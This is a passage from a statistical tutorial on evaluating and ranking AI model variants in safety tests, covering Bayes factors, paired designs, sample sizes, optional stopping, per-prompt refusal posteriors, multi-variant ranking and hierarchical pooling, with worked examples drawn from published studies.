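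### What pairing saves

If the prior width in points and the true gap stay the same, the number of items needed is proportional to σ², which shrinks as the variants fail on more of the same items:

| Share of items both variants fail | Share on which they disagree | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (independent outcomes) | 22% | 1,450 |
| 5% | 15% | 980 |
| 8% | 9% | 580 |

Two checkpoints of one system probably resemble the last row more than the first. A developer can check this by measuring the disagreement rate in a pilot run of about 100 items, because the calculation depends only on that rate and the gap.

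On the 0-to-10 harm score, pairing can reduce the number of items needed even more. The differences in the worked example had a standard deviation of 2 points, so their variance was 4. Suppose that item difficulty also has a standard deviation of 2 points. If the variants were tested on different items, each variant's items would add another 4 to the variance, for a total of 4 + 2 × 4 = 12. Each variant would then need 1,140 items instead of the 380 shared ones.

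### The limit on evidence for equality

The table has zeros because a suite of 380 items can't give 10 to 1 for "no difference" at this prior width. BF01 is highest for an exact tie, where it equals √(1 + r). Exceeding 10 to 1 therefore requires r above 99, which takes more than 396 items. Exceeding 3 to 1 takes more than 32 items.

Equally safe variants rarely tie exactly. When there is no difference between them, the suite needs about 2,060 items for an 80% chance of a Bayes factor of 10 to 1 in favor of no difference, and about 175 items for 3 to 1. Pawel and Held report a more extreme case from psychology, where the goal was a 95% chance of reaching 6 to 1. Detecting a medium-sized effect took 153 people per group, while confirming its absence took 6,691.

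A wider prior would lower these numbers, but only by making H1 less plausible. A better remedy is the normal moment prior that Pawel and Held use, a curve with two humps whose density falls to zero at "no difference". In their example, it cuts the 6,691 to 997 but raises the number of people per group needed to detect the effect from 153 to 302.

For the safety test, suppose that the humps are at ±0.2 standard deviations. An exact tie then gives a Bayes factor of 10 to 1 for equality with only 183 items, and a 380-item suite has a 64% chance of giving strong evidence for equality when the variants are equally safe. However, if the true difference is 0.1 standard deviations, the same suite gives strong evidence for "no difference" 15% of the time. That is acceptable only if a difference of that size doesn't matter.

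Checking whether a 95% interval lies inside a margin, as in the earlier example of two variants that each fail 5% of items, also takes many items. With a margin of 2 percentage points and equally safe variants that fail independently, an 80% chance of success takes

N = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 0.095/0.02² ≈ 2,500 items

where 0.095 is the variance of the differences. If the variants disagree on only 2.5% of items, the variance is 0.025 and the number falls to about 660. A developer who only has to rule out a decline can use a one-sided bound, which takes about 1,470 and 390 items.

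### Stopping early

Fixing the number of items in advance wastes items when the result becomes clear early. In a sequential test, the developer computes the Bayes factor at intervals and stops when it passes a threshold in either direction or when the items run out.

Suppose the developer of the 380-item test also checks the results after 190 items and stops if the Bayes factor exceeds 10. If the true difference is 0.2 standard deviations, 43% of tests stop early, which lowers the average number of items from 380 to about 300. The chance of detecting the difference rises slightly, from 80% to 82%, because some tests that pass the threshold at 190 items would have fallen back below it by 380. The false-alarm rate increases from 0.2% to 0.5%.

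Checking the Bayes factor more often raises the chance of a false alarm, but only up to a limit. If the variants are equally safe, the expected value of BF10 after the next item equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Because BF10 starts at 1 and can't fall below zero, it has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching 10, however often the developer looks. Pawel and Held (2026), in *Bayes Factor Group Sequential Designs*, found that the actual rate can be much lower. In their plans for a drug trial with this threshold, the rate of misleading evidence stayed below 5%.

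The direction odds have no such ceiling. Even if two variants are equally safe, z will eventually rise above 2 or fall below −2. A developer who keeps adding items until the odds that one variant is safer reach 39 to 1 is therefore certain to reach that threshold.

Early stopping also exaggerates the difference. Every test that stops in favour of A at 190 items shows a gap of at least 0.21 standard deviations, although the true gap is 0.20. A test can also stop while the Bayes factor favours the wrong conclusion. Pawel and Held show a simulated test with a real effect in which the Bayes factor favoured "no effect" by 3 to 1 after about 20 observations, but favoured an effect by more than 10 to 1 soon after 50.

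Their method calculates such rates without simulation by converting each Bayes factor threshold into a threshold for z. For one design with 61 looks at the data, this took seconds, while simulation took 20 minutes. They warn that the method may fail for small pass-or-fail samples with extreme probabilities. Many safety tests fit that description and still need simulation. The items must also come in random order, because if a suite begins with its easiest category, testing may stop before it reaches the hard ones.

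### Is optional stopping harmless?

Statisticians disagree about whether optional stopping, or deciding when to stop collecting data by looking at the results, damages a Bayesian analysis. They disagree partly about what counts as damage. Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, distinguish three meanings of the claim that Bayes factors can handle optional stopping: the result doesn't depend on the stopping rule, the posterior odds stay accurate, and false alarms stay under control.

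A stopping rule such as "stop at 10 to 1" makes some datasets more likely, but equally so under both hypotheses, so it cancels from the Bayes factor. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) concludes that even undisclosed optional stopping does no harm if the researcher reports a Bayes factor. The algebra is right as long as the prior doesn't depend on the planned number of items.

Whether the odds stay accurate is more contentious. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (De Heide and Grünwald, 2017) repeats a simulation by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder. He generated 20,000 datasets with no effect and 20,000 with an effect whose size was drawn from the prior, and stopped adding to each dataset when the odds reached 10 to 1 or it had 25 observations. Among datasets with odds of 3.5 to 1, about 3.5 times as many came from the favoured hypothesis as from the other. Because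 the odds matched these frequencies, Rouder concluded that optional stopping is no problem for Bayesians.

De Heide and Grünwald accept Rouder's simulation but dispute his conclusion, because he drew the true effects from the same prior he used in the analysis. Most researchers use a default prior that doesn't reflect their beliefs, so the guarantee has little bearing on the effects they study.

The 100-item safety test shows how much this can matter. Suppose that half of all pairs are equally safe and the other half differ by 0.1 standard deviations, while the analysis keeps its prior width of 0.5. A developer reports "no difference" whenever BF01 exceeds 3:

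| | Equal pairs reported as equal | Unequal pairs reported as equal |
|---|---|---|
| One look, at 100 items | 71% | 50% |
| Looks at 50 and 100 items, stopping at the first BF01 above 3 | 79% | 61% |

The odds in each report are at least 3 to 1, but the true odds are 1.4 to 1 with one look and 1.3 to 1 with two. Most of the error comes from the overly wide prior. Optional stopping adds to it because a second look gives unequal pairs another chance to pass as equal, and the share that do rises by 11 percentage points.

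For a developer hoping to show that a change did no harm, the dangerous error is missing a real difference between the variants. The limit on false alarms doesn't protect against this error, because it applies when the variants are equal. The developer's report should therefore include the stopping rule and its error rates for differences large enough to matter.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

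Evaluators may care more about measuring a score precisely than about choosing between hypotheses. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a UK AI Security Institute tool that decides when to stop based on precision instead of a Bayes factor. It stops repeating an item, or ends a whole test, when the 97% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 97% posterior probability) is narrower than a chosen width. A fallback rule can end the test if the interval stops shrinking before then.

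Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings, each with about 200 items and ten runs per item. The settings used pass-or-fail, 0-to-10 and continuous scores at low, medium and high performance. The tests covered mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing, but not safety. Pilditch ran every test to the end and compared the full score with the score at the point where optstop would have stopped. With a target width of 5 percentage points, optstop would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs. The two scores differed by 0.6 points on average and by 2.2 at most. Item-by-item comparisons showed equivalence in six settings and were inconclusive in the other three. The pooled effect of stopping early was close to zero.

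The savings are real, but they are measured against running every item ten times, which is generous for estimating an average score. The target interval is also too wide to separate variants with similar scores. If two variants each have a 97% interval 5 points wide, the gap between them has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a true gap of 3 points would usually remain unclear.

For pass-or-fail scores, the interval describes the average over the items tested and omits the variation that comes from which items were chosen. In Pilditch's simulations, 94% intervals contained the true rate for the wider population of items only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this to finite samples and to the indirect way the model estimates the population rate, but the missing item noise is enough to explain it. With ten runs per item, the simulated noise from items and from runs was equally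 large, and a 94% interval that omits one of two equal sources should contain the true rate 82% of the time.

Safety teams also need to consider how they code the scores, because the tool has an extra safeguard against missing rare successes when the success rate is below 1%, but none when it is above 99%. If a test counts refusals as successes, the safeguard won't apply to a system that almost always refuses. Scoring each harmful answer as a 1 instead solves this.

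### One posterior for each prompt

An average across prompts can hide a single prompt that nearly always gets a harmful answer. In *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore give each prompt its own failure or refusal probability, with a Beta posterior. They use these posteriors to calculate quantities such as the number of prompts that the system refuses more than 95% of the time.

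OpenAI's GPT-4o mini refused 98 of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench when it always chose its most probable next word. It then generated 50 responses to each request with normal randomness. From these samples, the most probable number of requests with a refusal rate above 95% was 94, and there was at least one request that it almost never refused.

The drop from 98 to 94 needs careful interpretation because, under the prior used, a request that the system refuses 50 times out of 50 still has a 2% chance of a true refusal rate below 95%. If 96 requests had perfect records, the expected number with a true refusal rate of at least 95% would be about 94. After 10 refusals out of 10, the chance of a true rate below 95% is 30%, so a count based on ten runs per request would make even a perfectly safe system look unreliable.

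Longjohn and colleagues also tested an algorithm that chooses which prompt to run next, picking the one whose next answer should most reduce the uncertainty in the count. They compared it with cycling through the prompts in order, over 1,000 replays of stored answers. In a second case study, on which of two systems a judge preferred on 80 prompts, the algorithm's estimate settled after about 35 runs per prompt on average, while the estimate from cycling had still not settled after 50. The algorithm made no clear difference on refusals, because nearly all the prompts looked alike and needed the same amount of checking. The same will often be true of a safety suite that a system mostly passes.

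### More runs or more items

The same preference study shows that extra runs per prompt don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompts. With 50 runs per prompt, the 95% interval for the average preference was 51% to 53%. But the most probable number of prompts on which one system won more than 75% of the time was 23 out of 80. That much variation between prompts implies a standard error of at least 1.6 points from the choice of prompts, or a 95% margin of error of at least about 3 points either way. The narrow interval therefore applies only to those 80 prompts, a limit that Longjohn and colleagues acknowledge.

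For two variants, let ρ again be the share of the variance that comes from the items. With m runs per item, the number of items needed is the single-run number multiplied by [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]. If ρ is 0.3, the 380 items become 167 with five runs each and 127 with 20. More runs per item cannot reduce this below 114. Five runs per item require 835 runs of each variant instead of 380, so repeating items is worthwhile only when items are expensive.

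How expensive they must be follows from minimising the total cost. If making one item costs as much as c runs of both variants, the best number of runs per item is

m = √(c · (1 − ρ)/ρ)

With ρ = 0.3, the best number of runs per item is about 5 if an item costs as much as 10 runs, and about 15 if it costs as much as 100. With ρ = 0.65, an item that costs as much as 10 runs should be run about 2 times. If the items already exist, they add no cost (c = 0), and the developer should run every available item once before repeating any. Reusing a suite across many releases spreads out the cost of each item, which favours writing more items.

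This formula is for averages. It doesn't apply when a developer wants to know how often one particular prompt gets a harmful answer, which only more runs of that prompt can show.

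## How should more than two variants be ranked?

A developer with ten variants could compute a Bayes factor for each of the 45 pairs, but the results may be inconsistent. Suppose variants A, B and C attempt the same 100 items, and on average B scores 0.3 points lower than A and C scores 0.3 points lower than B. With the standard error of 0.2 points and prior width of 1 point from the worked example, the Bayes factor favours "no difference" by 1.7 to 1 for A and B, and by the same odds for B and C. For A and C, it favours a difference by 15 to 1.

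The three results can't all be taken at face value, because if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. The probabilities are also inconsistent. At even prior odds, A and B have a 63% probability of being equal, and so do B and C. The probability that both equalities hold, and therefore that A equals C, must then be at least 26% (0.63 + 0.63 − 1), but the third Bayes factor implies only 6%.

Pairwise Bayes factors may not give a consistent ranking, because each comparison ignores the remaining variant and uses its own pair of hypotheses. If two hypotheses are instead each compared with the same third hypothesis, dividing one Bayes factor by the other compares them directly. In an example from *Simple Bayesian testing of scientific expectations in linear regression models* (2018), two hypotheses have Bayes factors of 10.06 and 0.38 against the same unconstrained alternative, so the Bayes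 factor for the first against the second is 10.06/0.38, or about 26.

### Chance gaps and the apparent winner

Comparing many variants also produces large gaps by chance. If ten variants are equally safe and their errors are independent, the best and worst scores will differ by an average of 3.08 standard errors of a single score. This equals about 2.2 standard errors of a difference, because the standard error of a difference is √2 times as large. For two variants chosen in advance, a gap of that size would give direction odds of about 60 to 1.

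With 100 items and τ/σ = 0.5, a pair of equally safe variants has a 1.7% chance of a Bayes factor above 3 in favor of a difference. Among ten equally safe variants, the chance that at least one of the 45 pairs exceeds 3 is 34%. To bring that down to 5%, the developer would have to raise the threshold from 3 to about 24.

The winner's score also tends to make it look safer than it is. Suppose that all ten variants fail 10% of the time and their outcomes on 100 items are independent. The one with the fewest failures will fail 5.7 items on average, so a developer who reports its score as its failure rate will understate that rate by almost half. Choosing that variant does no harm, since the others are no safer.

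Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on 14 capability benchmarks in *SOTA or Luck?*. They split each benchmark's tasks at random, chose the top system on one half and scored it again on the other. The winner's score on the first half was 2.4 percentage points too high on average. Their correction reduced the error to 0.7 points. The correction repeatedly draws a smaller sample of tasks, measures how much higher the winner scores on that sample than on the full set, and scales the excess down to the full number of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software tasks, it lowers the leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%. On two benchmarks with only 50 tasks, it lowers the top score by 3.1 and 3.9 points.

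If a developer controls the test, a simpler remedy is to run the winning variant again on items that were not used to choose it.

### One set of hypotheses for all variants

The contradiction between pairs disappears if each hypothesis is a grouping of all the variants by which ones are equal. Three variants can be grouped in five ways: all equal, all different, or one of the three pairs equal and the third variant different. Van den Bergh and Dablander (2022), in *Flexible Bayesian Multiple Comparison Adjustment Using Dirichlet Process and Beta-Binomial Model Priors*, call these groupings partitions. Five variants have 52 partitions and ten have 115,975, so their software searches the partitions at random instead of listing them all.

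The Bayes factor for two hypotheses doesn't depend on how many others the analyst considers, so the correction for multiple comparisons has to come from the prior probabilities. If every partition of ten variants is equally likely, the hypothesis that all ten are equal has a prior probability of 1 in 115,975. Van den Bergh and Dablander instead spread the prior over the number of distinct groups, with fewer groups more likely. Under their default, that hypothesis has a prior probability of 53%.

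Suppose three variants have average harm scores of 2.0 for A, 2.8 for B and 2.9 for C on the same 100 items. Each difference again has a standard error of 0.2 points and a prior width of 1 point. A is 4 standard errors from B and 4.5 from C, while B and C are half a standard error apart. The Bayes factor for B and C favours equal average scores by 4.5 to 1.

With the default prior over partitions, there is an 82% chance that B and C are equal and A differs from both, and an 18% chance that all three differ. A prior that makes one, two and three groups equally likely changes these figures to 60% and 40%. Either way, the remaining partitions together have a probability below 0.1%. First place is clear under both priors, and the choice of prior affects only how likely the other two are to be tied.

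### Bayes factors for an order

A developer may want to test an order directly, for example "A is safest, then B, then C". The usual method starts from an unconstrained hypothesis, in which the variants may take any order, and keeps only the part of its prior that satisfies the order. The Bayes factor of the order against the unconstrained hypothesis is then

**BF = (share of posterior draws in that order) / (share of prior draws in that order)**

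Each draw is a simulated set of the variants' true scores. A prior that treats three variants alike gives each of their six possible orders a probability of 1/6. If every posterior draw satisfies one order, that order's Bayes factor is 1 divided by 1/6, or 6, which is the maximum. For p variants the maximum is p!, or about 3.6 million for ten.

*BFpack* (2019), a software package for such tests, also allows equalities. An exact equality has no share of the draws, so the package uses the posterior density at equality divided by the prior density there, then multiplies by the ratio of shares for the rest of the order. The example gives:

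| Hypothesis | Posterior share | Prior share | Bayes factor against "any order" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safest, B and C in either order | over 0.999 | 1/3 | 3.0 |
| A, then B, then C | 0.69 | 1/6 | 4.1 |
| A, then C, then B | 0.31 | 1/6 | 1.9 |
| A safest, B and C equal | – | – | 9.0 |

The full order "A, then B, then C" can be true only if A is safest, but it has a higher Bayes factor than "A safest" because it makes a more specific prediction. Its posterior probability under the unconstrained hypothesis is only 69%, compared with more than 99.9% for "A safest".

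With ten variants, the Bayes factor can be very large for an order that is probably wrong somewhere. Suppose each neighbouring pair in the observed order has a 90% chance of being correct. If the nine comparisons were independent, the whole order would have a probability of 0.9⁹, or 39%. Ten variants have about 3.6 million possible orders, so the Bayes factor for this one would be 0.39 × 3.6 million, or about 1.4 million to 1.

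Software often turns these Bayes factors into probabilities by giving every listed hypothesis the same prior probability. *Prior Probabilities for Constrained Hypotheses* (Mulder, 2026) shows that the resulting probabilities then depend on which hypotheses are listed. In an earlier example with four groups, the probability of one order fell from 80% to 31% when the statistician Hal Stern added more orders to the analysis. In Mulder's example of a study of 152 people, one analyst gives an order of two effects a probability of 12%, while another gives "at least one effect exists" a probability of only 3%, although the order implies this.

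Mulder solves this by basing each order's prior probability on its share of the prior draws. The posterior probabilities then no longer depend on which hypotheses are listed, and a specific order can't be more probable than a broader claim that contains it. Mulder acknowledges the drawback that predicting the right order no longer raises a hypothesis's probability relative to "no difference". This doesn't matter for a safety ranking, because developers rarely have a theory that predicts the order.

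### Rank probabilities, practical equivalence and tiers

The same posterior draws give the probability that each variant holds each place in the ranking. In the example, A is first in more than 99.9% of draws, while B is second in 69% and C in 31%. These probabilities show how certain each place is.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) resamples problems and runs to produce a similar table for 16 systems on a coding test. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest score, 86.7%, but ranks first in only 57% of resamples, while o4-mini, at 86.1%, ranks first in 35%. Both rank in the top three in at least 98% of resamples. Only 3 of the 15 pairs of systems next to each other in the ranking can be distinguished at the 95% level.

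Rank probabilities ignore the size of the differences. With enough items, B would be almost certain to rank above C even if the gap were only 0.01 points. A region of practical equivalence deals with this by setting a margin below which a difference doesn't matter. If the margin is 0.3 points, the probability that B and C are practically equivalent is 83%, and the probability that A is safer than B by more than the margin is 99%. Practical equivalence need not be transitive, and this involves no contradiction, because two variants can each be within 0.3 points of a third and still be 0.5 points apart.

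Tiers group variants that the data can't distinguish. Xu and colleagues find an interval of plausible ranks for each system. They start a tier with the leader and add the next system as long as all the intervals in the tier share at least one rank. On SWE-bench Verified, the top tier holds 13 of 173 systems with 80% intervals and 29 with 99% intervals. The top tier holds 5 of 7 systems on one 50-task benchmark and 19 of 81 on the other.

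Each resample contains 268 of the 500 tasks, so its scores are about 1.4 times as noisy as scores on the full test. The intervals are therefore too wide as estimates of a system's true rank, but about right for predicting its rank on 500 new tasks. The intervals also don't account for noise between runs.

The border between two tiers is partly arbitrary, because the last system in one tier and the first in the next may be closer together than two systems in the same tier. Tiers help readers avoid overinterpreting small gaps, but a developer choosing between two variants should compare those two directly.

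### Partial pooling

The winner's curse arises from treating every score as if the others didn't exist. A hierarchical model instead assumes that the variants' true scores come from a common distribution, whose spread the data help to estimate. Each estimate then moves towards the group average:

estimate = average + B · (score − average), where B = t²/(t² + s²)

Here t is the standard deviation of the true scores and s is the standard error of one score. Statisticians call this method partial pooling, and they use "shrinkage" for the movement of each estimate towards the average. Suppose that ten variants fail 10% of items on average, their observed scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and s is 3 points. Then t is √(25 − 9) = 4 points and B is 16 / (16 + 9) = 0.64. If the top-ranked variant failed 3% of items, its estimated failure rate is 10 − 0.64 × 7, or about 5.5%.

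If all the variants attempt the same number of items and their scores are about equally noisy, B is the same for each and shrinkage doesn't change their order. Shrinkage can improve the order when the numbers of items differ. For example, if one variant failed 1 of 20 items (5%) and another failed 14 of 200 (7%), their estimates with the same average and spread are 8.7% and 7.7%. The second variant moves ahead because a good score on only 20 items could easily be luck.

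HiBayES, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, applies this to evaluations with several levels. Luettgau and colleagues arrange the results as a tree, with systems at the top, domains such as coding and reasoning below them, and individual benchmarks below those. On the log-odds scale, each estimate comes from a Gaussian centred on the estimate one level up. A poor score on one reasoning benchmark therefore lowers the estimate for another reasoning benchmark.

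In Luettgau and colleagues' first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding items and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items. Averaging over all items would give 78%, because most of them test reasoning. HiBayES estimates overall performance at about 65%, midway between the two domains. This reflects a choice about how much each domain should count, though Luettgau and colleagues present it as a correction. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) make the choice explicit by weighting each domain by how often users will need it. For safety, the weights should also reflect how much harm a failure does.

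A second example compares the same system with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. HiBayES finds clear differences on two of them, the same two where ordinary t-tests find differences. Pooling had little to correct because each benchmark had between 257 and 3,498 items.

The third uses GAIA, an agent benchmark with 165 tasks and about ten attempts at each. On most tasks, the attempts all succeeded or all failed, so Luettgau and colleagues gave each task its own success rate. They then used WAIC, an information criterion, to test whether more reasoning effort improves performance. The best model included both reasoning effort and separate task rates, while the null model had neither, so the best model's advantage can't be attributed to reasoning effort alone.

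WAIC also differs from a Bayes factor in how it handles equally safe variants. When comparing two variants with a wide prior, WAIC favours a difference roughly whenever z² exceeds 2. For equally safe variants, this error occurs in 16% of tests, however many items they contain. With a Bayes factor and a fixed prior, it becomes rarer as the number of items grows.

Luettgau and colleagues say that their approach needs no correction for multiple comparisons. That is right if there are enough data to estimate how much the variants differ, because the estimates for ten equally safe variants will then shrink towards one another. With few data, whether it is right depends on the prior for the spread between variants. HiBayES has quite a strong prior for the spread between domains, although Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues criticise it for using uninformative priors. The prior implies a standard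 deviation of around 0.1 on the log-odds scale, or 2.5 percentage points for success rates near 50%. Coding and reasoning in the first example differed by 1.8 on that scale. Data from 20 items may not outweigh such a prior, although data from thousands can.

This matters for safety because the outlier may be the result the developer most needs to see. Suppose a variant fails 10 of 20 items on cyberattacks and 2 of 20 in each of four other categories. Its overall failure rate is 18%. If the spread between categories is 0.2 on the log-odds scale, twice what the HiBayES prior suggests, the pooled estimate for cyberattacks is about 22%, compared with a raw rate of 50%. A developer who saw only the pooled estimate would miss the problem. A wider prior for the spread, or a distribution with heavier tails, would shrink the estimate for such a category much less. Reports should also give the raw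 counts next to the pooled estimates.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* finds that hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole clusters. Stable estimates are useful for ranking, but a strong prior makes estimates stable even when the prior is wrong.

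### How many runs until the order settles?

*Don't Pass@k* tested how quickly a ranking settles as runs accumulate. Eleven systems attempted four mathematics benchmarks 80 times, and the reference was the order after all 80 runs. Ranking by average accuracy took a mean of 27 runs to settle on the reference order for BrUMO'25 and 44 for HMMT'25. On AIME'25, it often did not settle within 80 runs. With 20 systems, none of the four rankings settled.

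Ranking by Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, took even more runs, about 49 and 70 on the first two benchmarks. A safety team that ranks variants by the chance of at least one harmful act in k attempts should expect the same problem.

Each benchmark has only 30 questions, and the study treats those questions as fixed. In one of its simulations, two systems have success rates of 60.8% and 62.1%, and separating them at the study's 95% level takes about 200 runs of every question. Even then, the order might not hold on other questions. If the gap between two systems varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 20 points, using a sample of 30 questions adds a standard error of 20/√30, or 3.7 points.

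The paper's non-overlap rule for 95% intervals requires a gap of 2.8 standard errors of the difference because it adds the two margins of error, even though independent errors partly cancel. For a single pair, the rule lowers the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.6%, but it detects a true gap of 2.8 standard errors only half the time, compared with 80% for an ordinary test. When variants share items, the rule discards even more information because it ignores the pairing.

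For the best and worst of ten equally safe variants, however, the rule isn't especially cautious. Their intervals separate in 15% of tests.

The paper's own rankings use a looser rule. Two neighbouring systems share a rank if their gap is below 1.645 standard errors of the difference. Five systems share fifth place on AIME'25 this way. Because the rule only applies to neighbours, the small gaps can add up to a large one between the first and last of the five.

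Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, extended the work to 20 systems and 72 ranking methods. With all 80 runs, most methods gave nearly the same order, so the choice of method matters little once there are enough data. With one run per question on HMMT'25, even the best methods ordered about 20 of the 190 pairs differently from the 80-run ranking.

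They also tried using one run at temperature zero as a prior. This made single-run rankings 16% to 52% less variable, but it biased them when the temperature-zero answers poorly represented the system's usual behaviour. On the four benchmarks combined, the rankings with this prior agreed less well with the reference. Using results from an older version of a system as the prior carries a similar risk in a safety test, since it would make a new regression look smaller than it is.

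### Placing a new variant among known ones

*Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation* estimates only a new system's position among known ones, rather than a full ranking. It uses six reference systems, all from OpenAI, so there are seven possible positions. The reference systems answered each of 50 questions ten times, with success rates from 14% to 82%. With all 50 questions, the method placed DeepSeek-R1 between o3-mini-high and o1.

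With 20 questions, the most probable position had a probability of at least 65% for each of the five systems tested. With ten or fewer questions, the highest probability fell below 50%. If the seven positions start out equally likely, a probability of 65% corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 11 for that position against the other six combined. This would count as "strong" evidence on Jeffreys's scale, even though there would still be a 35% chance that the position is wrong.

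Twenty questions are enough because the reference systems are widely spaced and the researchers picked questions on which earlier systems disagreed. The calculation also assumes that, for a system at a given position, answers to different questions are independent. A system that is good at mathematics and poor at history breaks this assumption, which makes the calculated probabilities too extreme.

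Safety tests rarely offer such favourable conditions. If the reference variants fail 2% and 8% of the time, a new variant's perfect score on 20 items favours the 2% rate by only 3.5 to 1. Choosing items on which earlier variants differed would help to rank the variants, but the score would no longer estimate a failure rate, and the test would miss harms that only the new variant causes. The method also requires variants to fall in the same order across harms, and the earlier comparison of safety benchmarks found different orders for different harms.

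### How the methods behave on a small test

The next table uses the earlier scores of 2.0, 2.8 and 2.9 for A, B and C, and shows what happens to each answer if the prior is ten times wider or if the same scores come from only 25 items.

| Question | 100 items | Wider prior | 25 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do A and B differ? (Bayes factor) | 430 to 1 for | 59 to 1 for | 2.1 to 1 for |
| Are B and C equal? (Bayes factor) | 4.5 to 1 for | 44 to 1 for | 2.6 to 1 for |
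| Is the order A, B, C? (Bayes factor against any order) | 4.1 to 1 for | 4.1 to 1 for | 3.4 to 1 for |
| Is A the safest? (probability) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |
| Are B and C within 0.3 points? (probability) | 83% | 82% | 57% |

The first two rows change most with the prior because they test an exact equality, and a wide enough prior always makes the Bayes factor favour equality. The third row compares pure orders, and its Bayes factor stays the same because widening the prior doesn't change the prior probability of any order. The probabilities in the last two rows hardly change either, but they assume that no two variants are exactly equal, so one variant would still appear to be the probable best even if all ten were identical.

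With 25 items, A is still very probably the safest, although the evidence that it differs from B is weak. The rule of Xu and colleagues, applied to the posterior draws, puts A in its own tier with 80% intervals but all three variants in one tier with 95% intervals. A developer who has to ship one of the three should choose A either way. A developer who publishes the ranking should report the rank probabilities and the margin for practical equivalence, and use a Bayes factor only to support a claim that two variants differ or are equal.
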